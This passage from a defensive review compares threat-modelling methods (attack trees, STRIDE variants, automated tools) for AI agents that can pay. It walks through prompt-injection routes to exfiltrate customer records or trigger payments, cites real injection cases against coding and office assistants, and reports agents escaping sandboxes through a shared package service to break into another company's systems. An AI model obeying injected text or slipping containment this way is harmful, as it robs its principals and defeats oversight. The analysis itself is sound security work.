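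The attacker can pick the easiest vector for each objective but must achieve every objective, so the hardest objective limits the attack's chance of success. The risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), for a maximum of 9. For accidents, the estimated likelihood of the error replaces the attacker's capability.

### The customer-data case

A malicious customer with little technical capability wants other customers' records, and sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. If the agent obeys them, it looks up the records and sends them out. A simplified version of the tree looks like this:

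- Customer records leave the business (AND)
  - The agent obeys the attacker (OR)
    - Instructions in a support email
    - Instructions in other text that reaches the agent
  - The records get out (OR)
    - Through a network command
    - By email
    - Through an image address in the agent's Telegram reply
    - Through an ordinary link in that reply

Telegram loads images automatically, so an image address that contains customer records leaks them without a click, whereas an ordinary link leaks them only if somebody clicks it. The impact is high because disclosing customer records has regulatory consequences.

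| Controls | The agent obeys | The records get out | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, recipient allow-list and output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox is a container without network access, so it blocks the network command. But the email-sending tool and the Telegram connection run outside the container, so the records can still get out as easily as before. The risk falls only when the developer also restricts outgoing email to listed recipients and has software remove or rewrite suspicious addresses in the agent's replies. Even then, the agent is just as likely to obey instructions in customers' emails, since reading those emails is part of its job.

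The final score of 3 depends on a judgement about how much skill it takes to get the records out. MATRA's tables give a 3 if the task takes moderate skill, which a customer of low capability only partly has. If it took little skill, the same controls would leave the likelihood at moderate and the risk at 6. The risk would also be 6 if the task took moderate skill but the attacker were the competitor, whose capability the example rates as moderate.

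### A loss without an attacker

In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but forgets to limit it to unpaid bookings. The command also cancels paid bookings, so customers receive false cancellation notices and the payment software tries to issue refunds.

This tree also has two objectives, although no attacker is pursuing them. The agent has to write a wrong command, which Van hamme and colleagues consider moderately likely, and the command has to take effect, which is highly likely because the agent can change anything in the database. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, moderate, and with high impact the risk is 6. If the agent's database account is read-only, the command fails, which reduces the likelihood to low and the risk to 3.

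The ratings are open to question here too. The impact assessment rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the scenario uses the high rating for deliberate damage because MATRA takes the highest rating across threat sources. With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4 instead of 6 by default, and 2 instead of 3 with the read-only account.

A read-only account also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent. The network sandbox would not help, because the agent needs database access for its work. The same is true in a third case, in which a web page gets the agent to run a query so large that the booking service stops. Limits on the time and cost of queries reduce that risk from 9 to 3.

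### What expert ratings can establish

Some of these conclusions hardly depend on the ratings. For example, anyone with access to the software can check whether the email tool runs outside the sandbox. If it does, the sandbox cannot stop records from leaving by email. An analyst can learn this from the tree without knowing how often such attacks happen.

The scores are much less informative. A risk of 9 doesn't mean three times the expected loss of a risk of 3. Eight of the nine scenarios are rated high impact, which leaves many of them tied, so the scores can't be used to identify a dominant path among those.

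Under the likelihood rule, closing one of several equally easy routes doesn't lower the score. The sandbox leaves the score at 9, though it might well prevent some real thefts because not every attacker would find another way out. For the same reason, the score doesn't rise when a system has many routes instead of one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. In the wallet's tree with a hardened key, for instance, the most likely branch accounts for less than half of the probability at the root.

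They also point out that a tree contains only the attacks the analyst knows about or finds in catalogues. The likelihoods come from expert judgement. Writing down a rating for every node makes it easier for a reviewer to object, but it doesn't supply the missing data. They propose calibrating the ratings with results from attack tests or operating logs. So far they have demonstrated the method on only one agent, and it may need extensions for systems in which agents pass messages to one another.

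### From a booking business to a wallet

MATRA's example models a booking business with no wallet, so its scores don't apply to funds, but the structure of its customer-data tree carries over. If the second objective is "a harmful payment gets signed" instead of "the records get out", the defender still has to make sure the controls cover every route. A recipient list that applies to transfers but not to permits would fail in the same way as the sandbox. The likelihood that the agent obeys would probably stay high too, because a shopping agent has to read merchants' pages just as the booking agent has to read customers' emails.

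The agent's workspace in this example also contains a file with database passwords and keys for outside services. If the developer kept a signing key in the same file, the agent could read it, and an attacker could use injection to steal it through much the same routes as the customer records.

An agent that has to make payments has no good equivalent of the read-only account. A spending cap comes closest, but it mainly limits the size of the loss. In MATRA, a cap would lower the impact rating only if the remaining loss fell into a lower category. The cap in the worked tree reduced the money that injection put at risk from $100,000 to $6,000. If the principal rated those losses high and moderate respectively, the risk score for a highly likely injection would fall from 9 to 6. Halving the cap might then leave the score unchanged, even though it would halve the possible loss.

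### Twelve vectors in agentic commerce

*SoK*, a review of agentic commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues, is the broadest analysis of agents that do hold money. Of the 142 works it covers, only 37 came from a search of two scholarly databases. The other 105 came from following references and from adding protocol documents, industry reports and similar material that databases index poorly. This approach is sensible in a new field, but it means the reviewers' own choices shaped most of the evidence.

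One published analysis divided an agent system into layers, including reasoning, tools, custody of keys, communication between agents, settlement, price feeds, identity and compliance. For each ordered pair of layers, it covered whether an attacker who compromised one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the other's defences. These eight layers alone give 56 pairs. The final list of 12 "cross-layer attack vectors" combined paths that had direct evidence with general categories drawn from other recurring paths.

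The third column of the table below gives the number of works that the review lists as direct support for each vector, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. The last column shows where each vector belongs in the wallet's attack tree.

| Vector | What happens | Direct support | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-transaction | Injected text triggers a signed transaction | 3 | Injection |
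| Tool-to-transaction | A tool alters the transaction after the agent has decided | 3 | Environment compromise |
| Tool-to-reasoning | A tool supplies false data | 3 | Environment compromise |
| Supply-to-integrity | A plugin with hidden code alters transactions | 2 | Environment compromise |
| Oracle-to-position | Slightly false prices cause losses that build up | 2 | Environment compromise or authorised-but-harmful |
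| Agent-to-market | Another agent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation | 2 | Authorised-but-harmful |
| Collusion-to-escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money held in escrow | 2 | Authorised-but-harmful |
| Prompt-to-key | Injected text gets past the protection of the key | 1 | Key theft or injection |
| Model-to-authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats the spending check | 1 | Environment compromise |
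| Identity-to-market | Fake identities gain trust and manipulate a market | 1 | Authorised-but-harmful |
| Negotiation-to-compliance | Agents split payments to avoid reporting thresholds | 1 | Outside the tree |
| Regulation-to-integrity | A gap in regulation allows money laundering | 1 | Outside the tree |

The last two vectors are outside the tree because the harm they describe is not a loss of the principal's money.

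The prompt-to-key vector is key theft if the agent reveals the key, and injection if the attacker's text only induces the wallet to sign without the key leaving it. Mao and colleagues describe prompt-to-key as coercing the signing itself, which hardened key management doesn't prevent.

Oracle-to-position attacks involve an oracle, a service that supplies outside data such as prices to programs on a blockchain. An attacker who controls the oracle has compromised the agent's environment. If the oracle works correctly but the attacker has manipulated the market whose price it reports, any resulting trade is an authorised-but-harmful operation. In both cases, each price distortion may be too small to look suspicious, so Mao and colleagues recommend monitoring results over a long period instead of looking for a single abnormal trade.

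The other two of the four vectors closest to the wallet are easier to classify. Prompt-to-transaction is the simplest form of injection. Tool-to-transaction is environment compromise, so training the model to resist injection won't stop it.

Two coders independently assigned a source layer and a target layer to 30 rows to test whether others could apply the layers consistently. On the 17 rows where both coders filled in both labels, they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.850 for the source, 0.833 for the target and 0.871 for the pair. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. If the coders left the hardest rows blank, these figures overstate how well they would agree in general. Agreement on layers also does not show whether an attack is common or practical.

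The evidence for some vectors is thin. Mao and colleagues describe regulation-to-integrity, model-to-authorisation and collusion-to-escrow as more speculative than the rest. The table lists two works as direct support for collusion-to-escrow, but both come from designers of escrow systems for agents. It lists only one for prompt-to-key, although the review doesn't include that vector among the speculative ones. That work also counts towards prompt-to-transaction and tool-to-transaction, so the table's counts aren't independent.

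Mao and colleagues consider prompt-to-transaction, tool-to-reasoning, tool-to-transaction and supply-to-integrity the most immediate risks, because they let an attacker turn public text, a tool or a software dependency directly into an authorised payment. Three of the four are forms of environment compromise, which suggests that a defender who has protected the key should not spend the whole remaining budget on injection. But the ranking is a judgement based on the literature, and researchers may have studied these attacks more because they are easier to demonstrate.

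### Attack graphs and machine-generated trees

Building an attack-path analysis by hand takes time, and the analyst may have to repeat it whenever the system changes. Two research groups have automated part of the work.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, a program that derives possible attacks from facts and logical rules. The user describes which agents an application contains, how they are connected and which of them have internet access. A database supplies known weaknesses of the agents' language models. At publication it had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. A rule might be that an agent is vulnerable to injection if it takes outside input, runs on a model with a known weakness and doesn't filter its input. MulVAL applies the rules until no new conclusions follow. This produces an attack graph, in which one step can lead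 to several goals, and ATAG ranks the paths through it.

The group tested ATAG on two applications, a trip planner with three agents and a system that answers emails. In the trip planner, an instruction planted in the request led one agent to a malicious website, and the finished itinerary sent the traveller to a place the attacker chose. In the email system, one message got the agents to reveal their instructions, and a second used that information to extract details of confidential emails. ATAG reproduced both attacks in its graphs. But the group had designed the attacks and written rules for these scenarios, so the test shows that the graphs can represent known attacks, but not whether ATAG would find attacks its designers had not thought of.

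ATAG's scores would also be a poor guide to a wallet's risks. ATAG estimates the impact of compromising an agent from its number of connections, so a payment agent that receives requests from only one other agent could get a low score even if it controls all the money. When a step has several preconditions, ATAG multiplies their scores. In the email system, the final step depends on the initial injection both directly and through later steps, so ATAG counts the injection more than once. This makes the attack look less likely, much like the double-counted host compromise in the wallet's tree.

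In *THREATFOREST*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) describe a program in which language-model agents read an application's source code, propose threats and build an attack tree with AND and OR nodes for each one. The program then matches each attack step with a technique in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, suggests defences and estimates the probability that an attacker reaches each node. A run takes about nine minutes and costs about $8.

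The researchers tested it on seven cloud applications, including a travel-booking service and a chatbot. None of the applications was a wallet. Three language-model raters scored the results, and a fourth model could confirm or lower the scores. On a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, the attack trees averaged 0.64. The panel accepted only 29% of the matches with the catalogue. Human experts can review the panel's decisions, but the published scores do not depend on that review.

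The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which a single agent using the same model did the whole analysis in one conversation. Its trees scored 0.59, and the panel accepted 63% of its catalogue matches. Overall it scored slightly higher than the full system, at 0.68 against 0.63, and it cost $1.33. The full system had better coverage, producing about 240 attack steps per application against the simpler method's 87. That may be worth the extra cost to a defender worried about missing an attack, as long as someone has time to remove the bad suggestions.

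| | MATRA | ATAG | ThreatForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | System documents, source code and the owner's impact ratings | Description of the agents, and a database of model weaknesses | Source code |
| Output | Attack trees with risk scores | Attack graphs with ranked paths | Attack trees, catalogue matches, defences and probabilities |
| Source of likelihoods | Expert judgement | Success rates of known attacks | A formula based on features of each step |
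| Validation | One worked example | Two applications, with attacks by the designers | Seven applications, scored mainly by language models |

ThreatForest's probabilities deserve particular caution. The formula uses features such as a step's depth in the tree and how closely the step's description resembles the matching catalogue entry, but the panel rejected most of those matches. None of the published scores measures how accurate the probabilities are. ThreatForest also builds each tree separately, so a compromised account that makes two threats possible appears twice. Leo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the trees afterwards.

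These programs are most useful for listing candidate attacks. A person still has to decide which attacks apply to a particular wallet, merge their shared steps, and find better numbers.

### The case for treating the model as untrusted

Van hamme and colleagues conclude from their example that limiting what the agent can do reduces risk more reliably than trying to stop injection. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from attacks on real products. They argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it.

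One published analysis examines eleven attacks and explains each as a violation of established computer security principles. These include least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs) and complete mediation (checking every route to a protected operation). The others concern information flow, protecting trusted code against tampering, and human error.

A malicious ticket in the work-tracking system Jira caused the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a developer's computer, possibly including credentials for cloud services. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off some or all of the confirmation prompts. Small changes in wording got past the model's built-in protections. Restricting the agent to the files it needed for its current task would have protected the other files, whatever the ticket contained. For an agent that holds funds, the equivalent is to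 keep the signing key where the agent can't read it.

In another case, a message with hidden instructions led Microsoft 365 Copilot to collect private data and put it in a link that sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend filtering the output and requiring approval for access to sensitive data, but admit that this gives only partial protection, because nobody can list all the safe web addresses.

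Christodorescu and colleagues accept that making the models themselves more robust can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. They object to relying on this alone, because a model may behave differently from one run to the next and an attacker can keep changing the input. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness, and attackers have found inputs that get past both. A policy engine with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same payment request, however persuasive the text that prompted it.

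The eleven cases support this argument but can't show how much a system-level approach would help. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the attacks and worked out in hindsight which principles would have prevented them. They did not build or test the defences, and none of the attacks involved a wallet. They conjecture that better separation of instructions and data, better access policies and better tracking of information would eliminate a large fraction of attacks if several open research problems were solved.

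One of those problems is less severe for payments. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is hard to enforce in software because what counts as "sensitive" depends on the context. A policy engine can compare a payment's recipient, amount and token with fixed limits, although it can't check whether the payment is sensible.

Tracking information is harder. The system would label text from a web page as untrusted and apply the same label to anything the model produces from it. But a shopping agent takes the price and address from the merchant's terms, so every purchase would carry the label and a strict rule would block them all. Designers would have to allow exceptions, such as accepting signed payment terms from a known merchant. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a signature establishes where data came from but not that it is safe.

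A different objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any restrictions. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with some of their model-level safeguards disabled, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. No outside attacker directed the agents. They were in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet.

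In the paper's analysis, this was a failure of complete mediation, because the package service could make requests the agents were not allowed to make themselves. MATRA's sandbox had the same flaw, with an email tool instead of the package service. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the incident doesn't prove containment ineffective. That is fair, but one could explain almost any breach afterwards as a missing check, so the argument is only useful if a defender can find the missing checks in advance. For a wallet, this means listing every service the agent can reach and testing whether any of them can request a signature or change the limits without going through the policy engine.

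## STRIDE for machine-learning systems compared with attack trees

A STRIDE analysis also begins by listing every service that an agent can reach. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram of the outside parties, the programs, the data stores and the flows between them, and marks trust boundaries between parts with different privileges. In the coffee purchase, the outside parties are the principal, Bean & Byte and the blockchain. The programs are the agent, the policy engine and the wallet, and the stores hold the agent's memory, the spending limits and the signing key. Trust boundaries separate the agent from the merchant's server and from the wallet.

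### Six questions at each element

The analyst then works through the diagram looking for the six types of threat. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, describe two ways of doing this. In the per-element version, the analyst takes each program, store, flow and outside party in turn, using a chart of the threats that apply to each type of element. In the per-interaction version, the analyst takes each exchange between two elements. When Bean & Byte's server sends its payment terms to the agent, for example, the six questions might produce this list:

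| Threat | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An impostor's server answers in Bean & Byte's name |
| Tampering | Someone changes the recipient's address on the way |
| Repudiation | Bean & Byte later denies having sent these terms |
| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper learns what the principal is buying |
| Denial of service | The server sends so much data that the agent misses the Friday deadline |
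| Elevation of privilege | Text in the terms gets the agent to make a payment that the merchant has no right to request |

A list like this makes it hard to overlook an entire type of threat. An attack tree would also show how the threats are related. The impostor, the changed address and the planted text would be alternatives under an OR node, because each could send the same 25 dollars to a thief. The planted text could succeed only with the policy engine's permission, so an AND node would join those two conditions.

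### Adapting the categories to machine learning

STRIDE predates modern machine learning, and its categories are not specific to training data or models. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani proposed an adaptation called STRIDE-AI in a 2021 conference paper. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes it more fully. The analyst lists the assets at each stage of a model's life, such as raw data, labelled data and the trained model, then uses failure mode and effects analysis to identify what each asset is supposed to do and how it could fail. Each failure violates one or more security properties, and each property corresponds to a STRIDE threat.

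For this to work, Mauri and Damiani had to redefine the properties. Availability, for instance, means that the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from noise. They define confidentiality for training data more formally. Let F be a model trained on a data set f, and let F′ be the model trained on the same data with one entry e replaced by a random entry. The data set is confidential if, for every choice of e, someone observing F can infer the same information about e as someone observing F′.

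One case study applied STRIDE to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. One threat it identified was tampering with the training data. A threat tree showed two ways to do this: adding false data or changing the labels on genuine data. Devices at the power stations sign their measurements, so an analyst can delete the branch for false data. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't protect them. STRIDE identified the type of threat, and the tree showed that the existing defence would stop only one form of it.

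Mauri and Damiani then rated three threats with DREAD, which averages five scores for factors such as damage and ease of exploitation. The threats scored 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all medium risk. They warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, add that the evaluation covered a single use case and involved no users.

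Much of this version of STRIDE-AI concerns training, but the principal of a shopping agent will usually rely on a model that another company trained. The more immediate threats arise while the agent is running. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) is closer to that situation. It keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool use and subversion of the agent's reasoning.

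ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several models that can interpret images examine a diagram of the system and list threats, and a separate language model combines their lists. The developers trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

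Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they publish no accuracy figures. Their evidence is sample outputs and training curves, and they acknowledge that the curves suggest overfitting, meaning the model may have learned the training diagrams too closely. Without counts of missed threats and false alarms, readers can't judge how well ASTRIDE would work on a real wallet.

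*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a separate framework with the same name, which reinterprets each STRIDE category for AI. Tampering becomes poisoning data or models, information disclosure becomes recovering training data by querying the model, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", in which an attacker gets a model to ignore its safety training. The analyst maps the data flows, looks for these threats at each trust boundary, draws attack trees, and then chooses defences using a risk score, calculated as likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5.

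They tested the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 adversarial prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they removed markup from the retrieved documents and wrapped the emails in markers, 15% succeeded and the risk score fell from 20 to 10.

This result is encouraging for the two defences, although the paper describes no attempt to adapt the prompts to them. The paper also reports an 85% success rate for one group of attacks, which would be 25.5 successes in 30 attempts, so at least some of the rates must be rounded. More fundamentally, the test measures the chatbot's defences rather than the method of analysis. Someone using ordinary STRIDE, or no method at all, might have chosen the same two defences. None of the three projects compared analysts using the adapted categories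 with analysts using the original ones.

### A wallet analysed with both methods

The closest thing to a side-by-side case for agents that hold funds is *XRPL Agent Wallet MCP Server* (2026), a threat model for software that lets an AI agent create wallets and sign transactions on the XRP Ledger, a public blockchain. It is a draft from a small open-source project. It lists its author only as "Security Specialist", and the approval boxes for the security lead, technical lead and product owner are empty. It is useful as an example but has no particular authority.

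The draft contains 22 entries arranged by STRIDE category:

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 3 | Someone impersonates an authorised agent |
| Tampering | 4 | Someone changes the spending rules |
| Repudiation | 2 | A user denies having authorised a transaction |
| Information disclosure | 5 | An attacker extracts a key from memory |
| Denial of service | 4 | An attacker uses up the allowed number of requests |
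| Elevation of privilege | 4 | Injected text causes payments beyond the policy |

A second list ranks 20 threats. Only prompt injection is rated "critical", because its likelihood was judged high and its impact critical. Extracting a key from memory was judged to have the same impact but medium likelihood, so it is one of nine threats rated "high". The other ten are rated "medium".

This order matches the wallet's tree after hardening, but the draft doesn't describe a hardened key. The server stores the key in an encrypted file and decrypts it in ordinary memory to sign. The draft lists an enclave as a required defence against memory extraction but postpones it to a later phase.

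The ranking also depends on how well the policy engine works. "Critical" impact means complete compromise of the key or loss of all the funds. If a spending cap reduced the worst loss from injection to a "significant" one, the impact would be high instead of critical, and the draft's matrix would rate injection high, the same as memory extraction. The matrix does not always determine the rating. Theft of the key file and leakage of a backup both have medium likelihood and high impact, yet the draft ranks the theft high and the leak medium.

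The draft also contains four attack trees, which cover prompt injection, extracting keys from memory, malicious software dependencies and attacks on the wallet's password. The password tree best shows what a tree can add. An attacker can guess passwords on the running server, intercept the password, or steal the encrypted key file and guess the password offline. The last option works only if both steps succeed.

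In the ranked list, theft of the key file, leakage of a backup and password guessing are three separate threats. The tree shows that a leaked backup is one way to get the file, and that the file is little use without the password. A defender can stop the offline attack by protecting every copy of the file or by making the password too hard to guess. Locking the account after several failed guesses would help on the running server but not offline, because an attacker with a copy of the file can keep guessing on another computer.

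The table's advantage is that it includes threats unrelated to the trees' roots, such as repudiation and denial of service, which none of the four trees covers. Repudiation matters after a disputed payment, when the principal and the company running the agent may disagree about what the agent had permission to do. Without reliable logs, they may never settle the dispute. Denial of service could cost a trading agent a lot of money if it couldn't sell while a price was falling. Even the tree with the root "funds move against the principal's interest" would not include this loss, because the funds don't move.

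Both parts of the draft omit some attack paths. The server gives the agent one tool that exports key material and another that changes the policy, and injected text might lead the agent to use either. But the tree for key extraction covers only memory, and none of the ranked threats describes injection followed by key export. The ranked list attributes configuration changes to a compromised operator, not to the agent. A tree that began with lost funds and included every way to get the key or remove the cap would make these omissions easier to notice, though the analyst would still have to think of the two tools.

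### An injection tree with unclear labels

The draft's injection tree has a different problem. In outline, with its labels unchanged, it looks like this:

- Unauthorised transaction (no label)
  - Bypass the policy engine (AND)
    - Inject malicious text (OR)
    - Exploit gaps in the policy (OR)
  - Manipulate the transaction (AND)
    - Change the destination (OR)
    - Change the amount (OR)
    - Add unauthorised fields (OR)
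  - Circumvent human review (AND)
    - Deceive the reviewer (OR)
    - Wear the reviewer down with many requests (OR)

Normally, a label describes how a node's own children combine. On that reading, an attacker would have to change the destination, change the amount and add fields in the same transaction, and also both deceive the reviewer and wear them down. This is far too strict, since changing the destination alone could be enough to steal the money.

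The labels might instead describe how each node combines with its siblings. The attacker would then need all three main steps but could achieve each one in any of the ways listed below it. The password tree, where "obtain keystore file" and "brute force password" are both marked AND, makes sense only under this reading. In the injection tree, however, this reading implies that malicious text is enough to bypass the policy engine even if the policy has no gaps, which is what a policy engine is meant to prevent.

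The choice can greatly change the calculated probability of a successful attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven lowest nodes in the outline succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and that the attacker needs all three main steps. If the labels describe siblings, the probability at the root is 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.49. If they describe a node's own children, it is 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.25, or about 0.008, which is lower by a factor of 63.

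Neither reading allows for payments that nobody reviews, although the draft recommends human review only above a threshold. A clearer version would be:

- A harmful payment through injection (AND)
  - The attacker's text reaches the agent
  - The agent obeys the text
  - The policy engine permits the payment
  - No person stops the payment (OR)
    - The amount is below the review threshold
    - The reviewer is deceived or too tired to notice

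This is the injection branch of the wallet's tree with human review added. It also separates the injected text reaching the agent from the agent following it, which the draft combines in a single node. These two steps need separate estimates because different defences affect them.

A STRIDE table does not show how threats combine, so it cannot contain a mistake about that. An attack tree does show it, and a reviewer can find such a mistake by asking what each label means. If only the table is kept, confusion about what an attacker needs might go unnoticed.

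### Where the four branches fall in STRIDE

The wallet's branches don't correspond neatly to STRIDE categories:

| Branch | STRIDE categories |
|---|---|
| Key theft | Information disclosure when the key leaks, then spoofing when the thief signs as the principal |
| Environment compromise | Tampering with code or transactions, spoofing of a service, or elevation of privilege on the host |
| Injection | Elevation of privilege in the XRPL draft, but tampering or spoofing are also defensible |
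| Authorised-but-harmful operation | Usually none |

Injection is hard to classify because the agent already has permission to pay. Elevation of privilege is a reasonable choice because the attacker gains the use of that permission. But planting text in the agent's memory is also tampering, and passing text off as the principal's is also spoofing. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz treat injection as alignment bypass, their version of elevation of privilege, while Bandara and colleagues put it in their new category. Counting the threats in each category is therefore a poor way to measure how much injection contributes to the risk.

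Some authorised-but-harmful operations seem to violate none of the six properties. For example, suppose Bean & Byte takes the money and ships no coffee. The server really belongs to Bean & Byte, so authentication holds. Nobody has altered the terms or the payment, no secret has leaked, and every system is working. Bean & Byte admits that it received the money, and the agent had permission to send it.

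STRIDE would apply if the story were slightly different. If Bean & Byte denied receiving the payment, that would be repudiation, although the blockchain record would make the denial hard to sustain. If the seller had used false identities to build up its reputation, that would be spoofing. An analyst would find this spoofing threat only if the diagram included the marketplace's system for identities and reviews, not just the wallet.

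Price manipulation is harder to classify. A trader who drives up a token's price by buying it hasn't falsified any data, because the market price correctly reflects what people paid. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection against changes by unauthorised third parties, which excludes this case because the trader had permission to trade. Under a broader definition, it might still count as tampering with the agent's input.

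The agent's own mistakes are the best counterexample to the claim. Under the usual definition of availability, an agent that is running and answering requests is available, even if it makes bad payments. Mauri and Damiani's definition also requires its outputs to be useful and to reflect the model's intended purpose. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that sent a stranger about $450,000 instead of $320, arguably did not meet that requirement. So the claim holds for the original six properties in the main cases, but not for every adaptation of STRIDE to machine learning.

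The claim is also partly true by definition. An incident only belongs in this branch if nobody stole a key, subverted the software or injected an instruction, which rules out most of what STRIDE covers. The XRPL draft provides more practical evidence, since none of its 22 entries describes a dishonest seller or a manipulated market. But its four attack trees don't include them either, because the root of the most relevant one is an "unauthorized" transaction.

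### Adding categories and misuse cases

Someone who uses STRIDE could reply that it is a set of prompts and that analysts can add more. ASTRIDE shows how easy this is. An analyst could add a category called "harmful use of legitimate authority" and look for it wherever the agent can spend money. This would cover the dishonest merchant, whom ASTRIDE's own category misses because the merchant subverts neither the agent's reasoning nor its tools.

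The analyst could also write misuse cases. In software design, a use case describes something a person wants to do with a system, such as buying a coffee subscription. A misuse case describes how someone could cause harm, for instance by accepting the payment and shipping nothing. Misuse cases can represent some of the structure of an attack tree. In *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, Sindre and Opdahl (2005) point out that an OR node corresponds to a general misuse case with several variants, such as different ways to obtain a password. Their notation has no explicit equivalent of an AND node, although preconditions can imply one. Sindre and Opdahl suggest that adding an equivalent might be straightforward.

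This is a good reply to the charge that STRIDE cannot handle authorised losses, but a less convincing defence of going through the diagram element by element. Whether a purchase harms the principal depends on the whole transaction, including what arrives afterwards, and not on any one program or data flow. It makes more sense to ask once, at the start, which payments the principal would regret. An attack tree begins in a similar way, with what *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of tree-based methods, calls a feared event.

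### What experiments have found

The available experiments give only indirect evidence about whether STRIDE or attack trees are better. Some, such as *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014), compare attack trees with misuse cases. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) summarises two such comparisons. In one, participants identified more threats with attack trees, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other, participants also performed better with trees. These results slightly favour trees over misuse cases, but they don't show how either compares with STRIDE.

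Other experiments compare versions of STRIDE with each other. Mbaka and Tuma had 45 master's students, working mostly in pairs, analyse a home-monitoring system. They checked the students' threats against a list they had prepared. The averages per team were:

| | Per element (12 teams) | Per interaction (10 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in hours | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Correct threats | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats | 11.25 | 9.50 |
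| Average share correct | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The two versions showed no statistically significant differences in productivity or precision, but the experiment could not establish that they were equivalent either. In the original study, with 110 students in larger teams, the per-element version did slightly better. A principal choosing between them can reasonably pick whichever seems easier.

The number of incorrect threats is more striking, with one team listing 63. This partly reflects the marking, because the researchers counted any entry without a description or a stated assumption as wrong. Even so, a long STRIDE table is weak evidence of a thorough analysis. As in earlier studies, the students also found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four types. This could matter for agents because the XRPL draft puts injection, the threat it ranks highest,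 under elevation of privilege. A beginner who struggles with that category might miss injection. But most of these students were new to the subject, and their task involved neither AI agents nor payments.

Evidence from industry suggests that focusing early on the most serious harm helps. *Finding security threats that matter* describes two case studies comparing STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that focuses on the critical parts of a system. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods. A separate account of one industrial case, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, reports that the group that put risk first identified twice as many of the most serious threats. This group also worked out possible attacks in detail and debated their feasibility. The researchers deliberately used few participants to keep the sessions realistic, so the factor of two is uncertain. Because eSTRIDE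 is a form of STRIDE, these results support starting from serious losses more than they support drawing attack trees.

There is even less evidence on AI systems. Von der Assen and colleagues asked users to recreate an expert threat model of a healthcare platform with ThreatFinderAI, a tool that suggests threats for each part of a diagram. They reported that users found the tool easy to use. A user test is better evidence than a demonstration by the designers alone, but this one didn't compare STRIDE with attack trees.

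None of these experiments compares STRIDE with attack trees directly, and none concerns AI agents. They also don't test whether two analysts using the same method would reach the same conclusions. There is reason to doubt that they would, since the XRPL draft classifies tampering with the audit log as tampering in one table and as repudiation in another. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also acknowledge that their risk scores rely heavily on judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors.

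A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give several teams the same description of a wallet and the same amount of time, and have some use STRIDE and others draw attack trees. They should count both the individual threats and the complete paths to a loss that each team found, since counting only threats would ignore the main advantage of trees. They should also include losses that involve no attacker and threats that don't move funds, so that neither method's usual starting point decides the result.

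For a small project, the effort a method takes may matter as much as its coverage. The students in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment found STRIDE time-consuming and tedious. Attack trees are demanding in a different way, because designing one requires detailed knowledge of both attack trees and the system, as *A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) notes.

For a paying agent, an analyst can reduce the work by first choosing the loss that the principal most wants to avoid and making it the root of a single tree. The six STRIDE questions can then help find leaves, especially where outside text reaches the agent and where the agent requests a signature. Any threats of repudiation or denial of service that don't lead to the root can go in a separate list. The XRPL draft works in the opposite direction, from categories to ranked threats to trees, which may be why its trees omit authorised losses,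 as the table does.

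## Experiments on injection against agents that can pay

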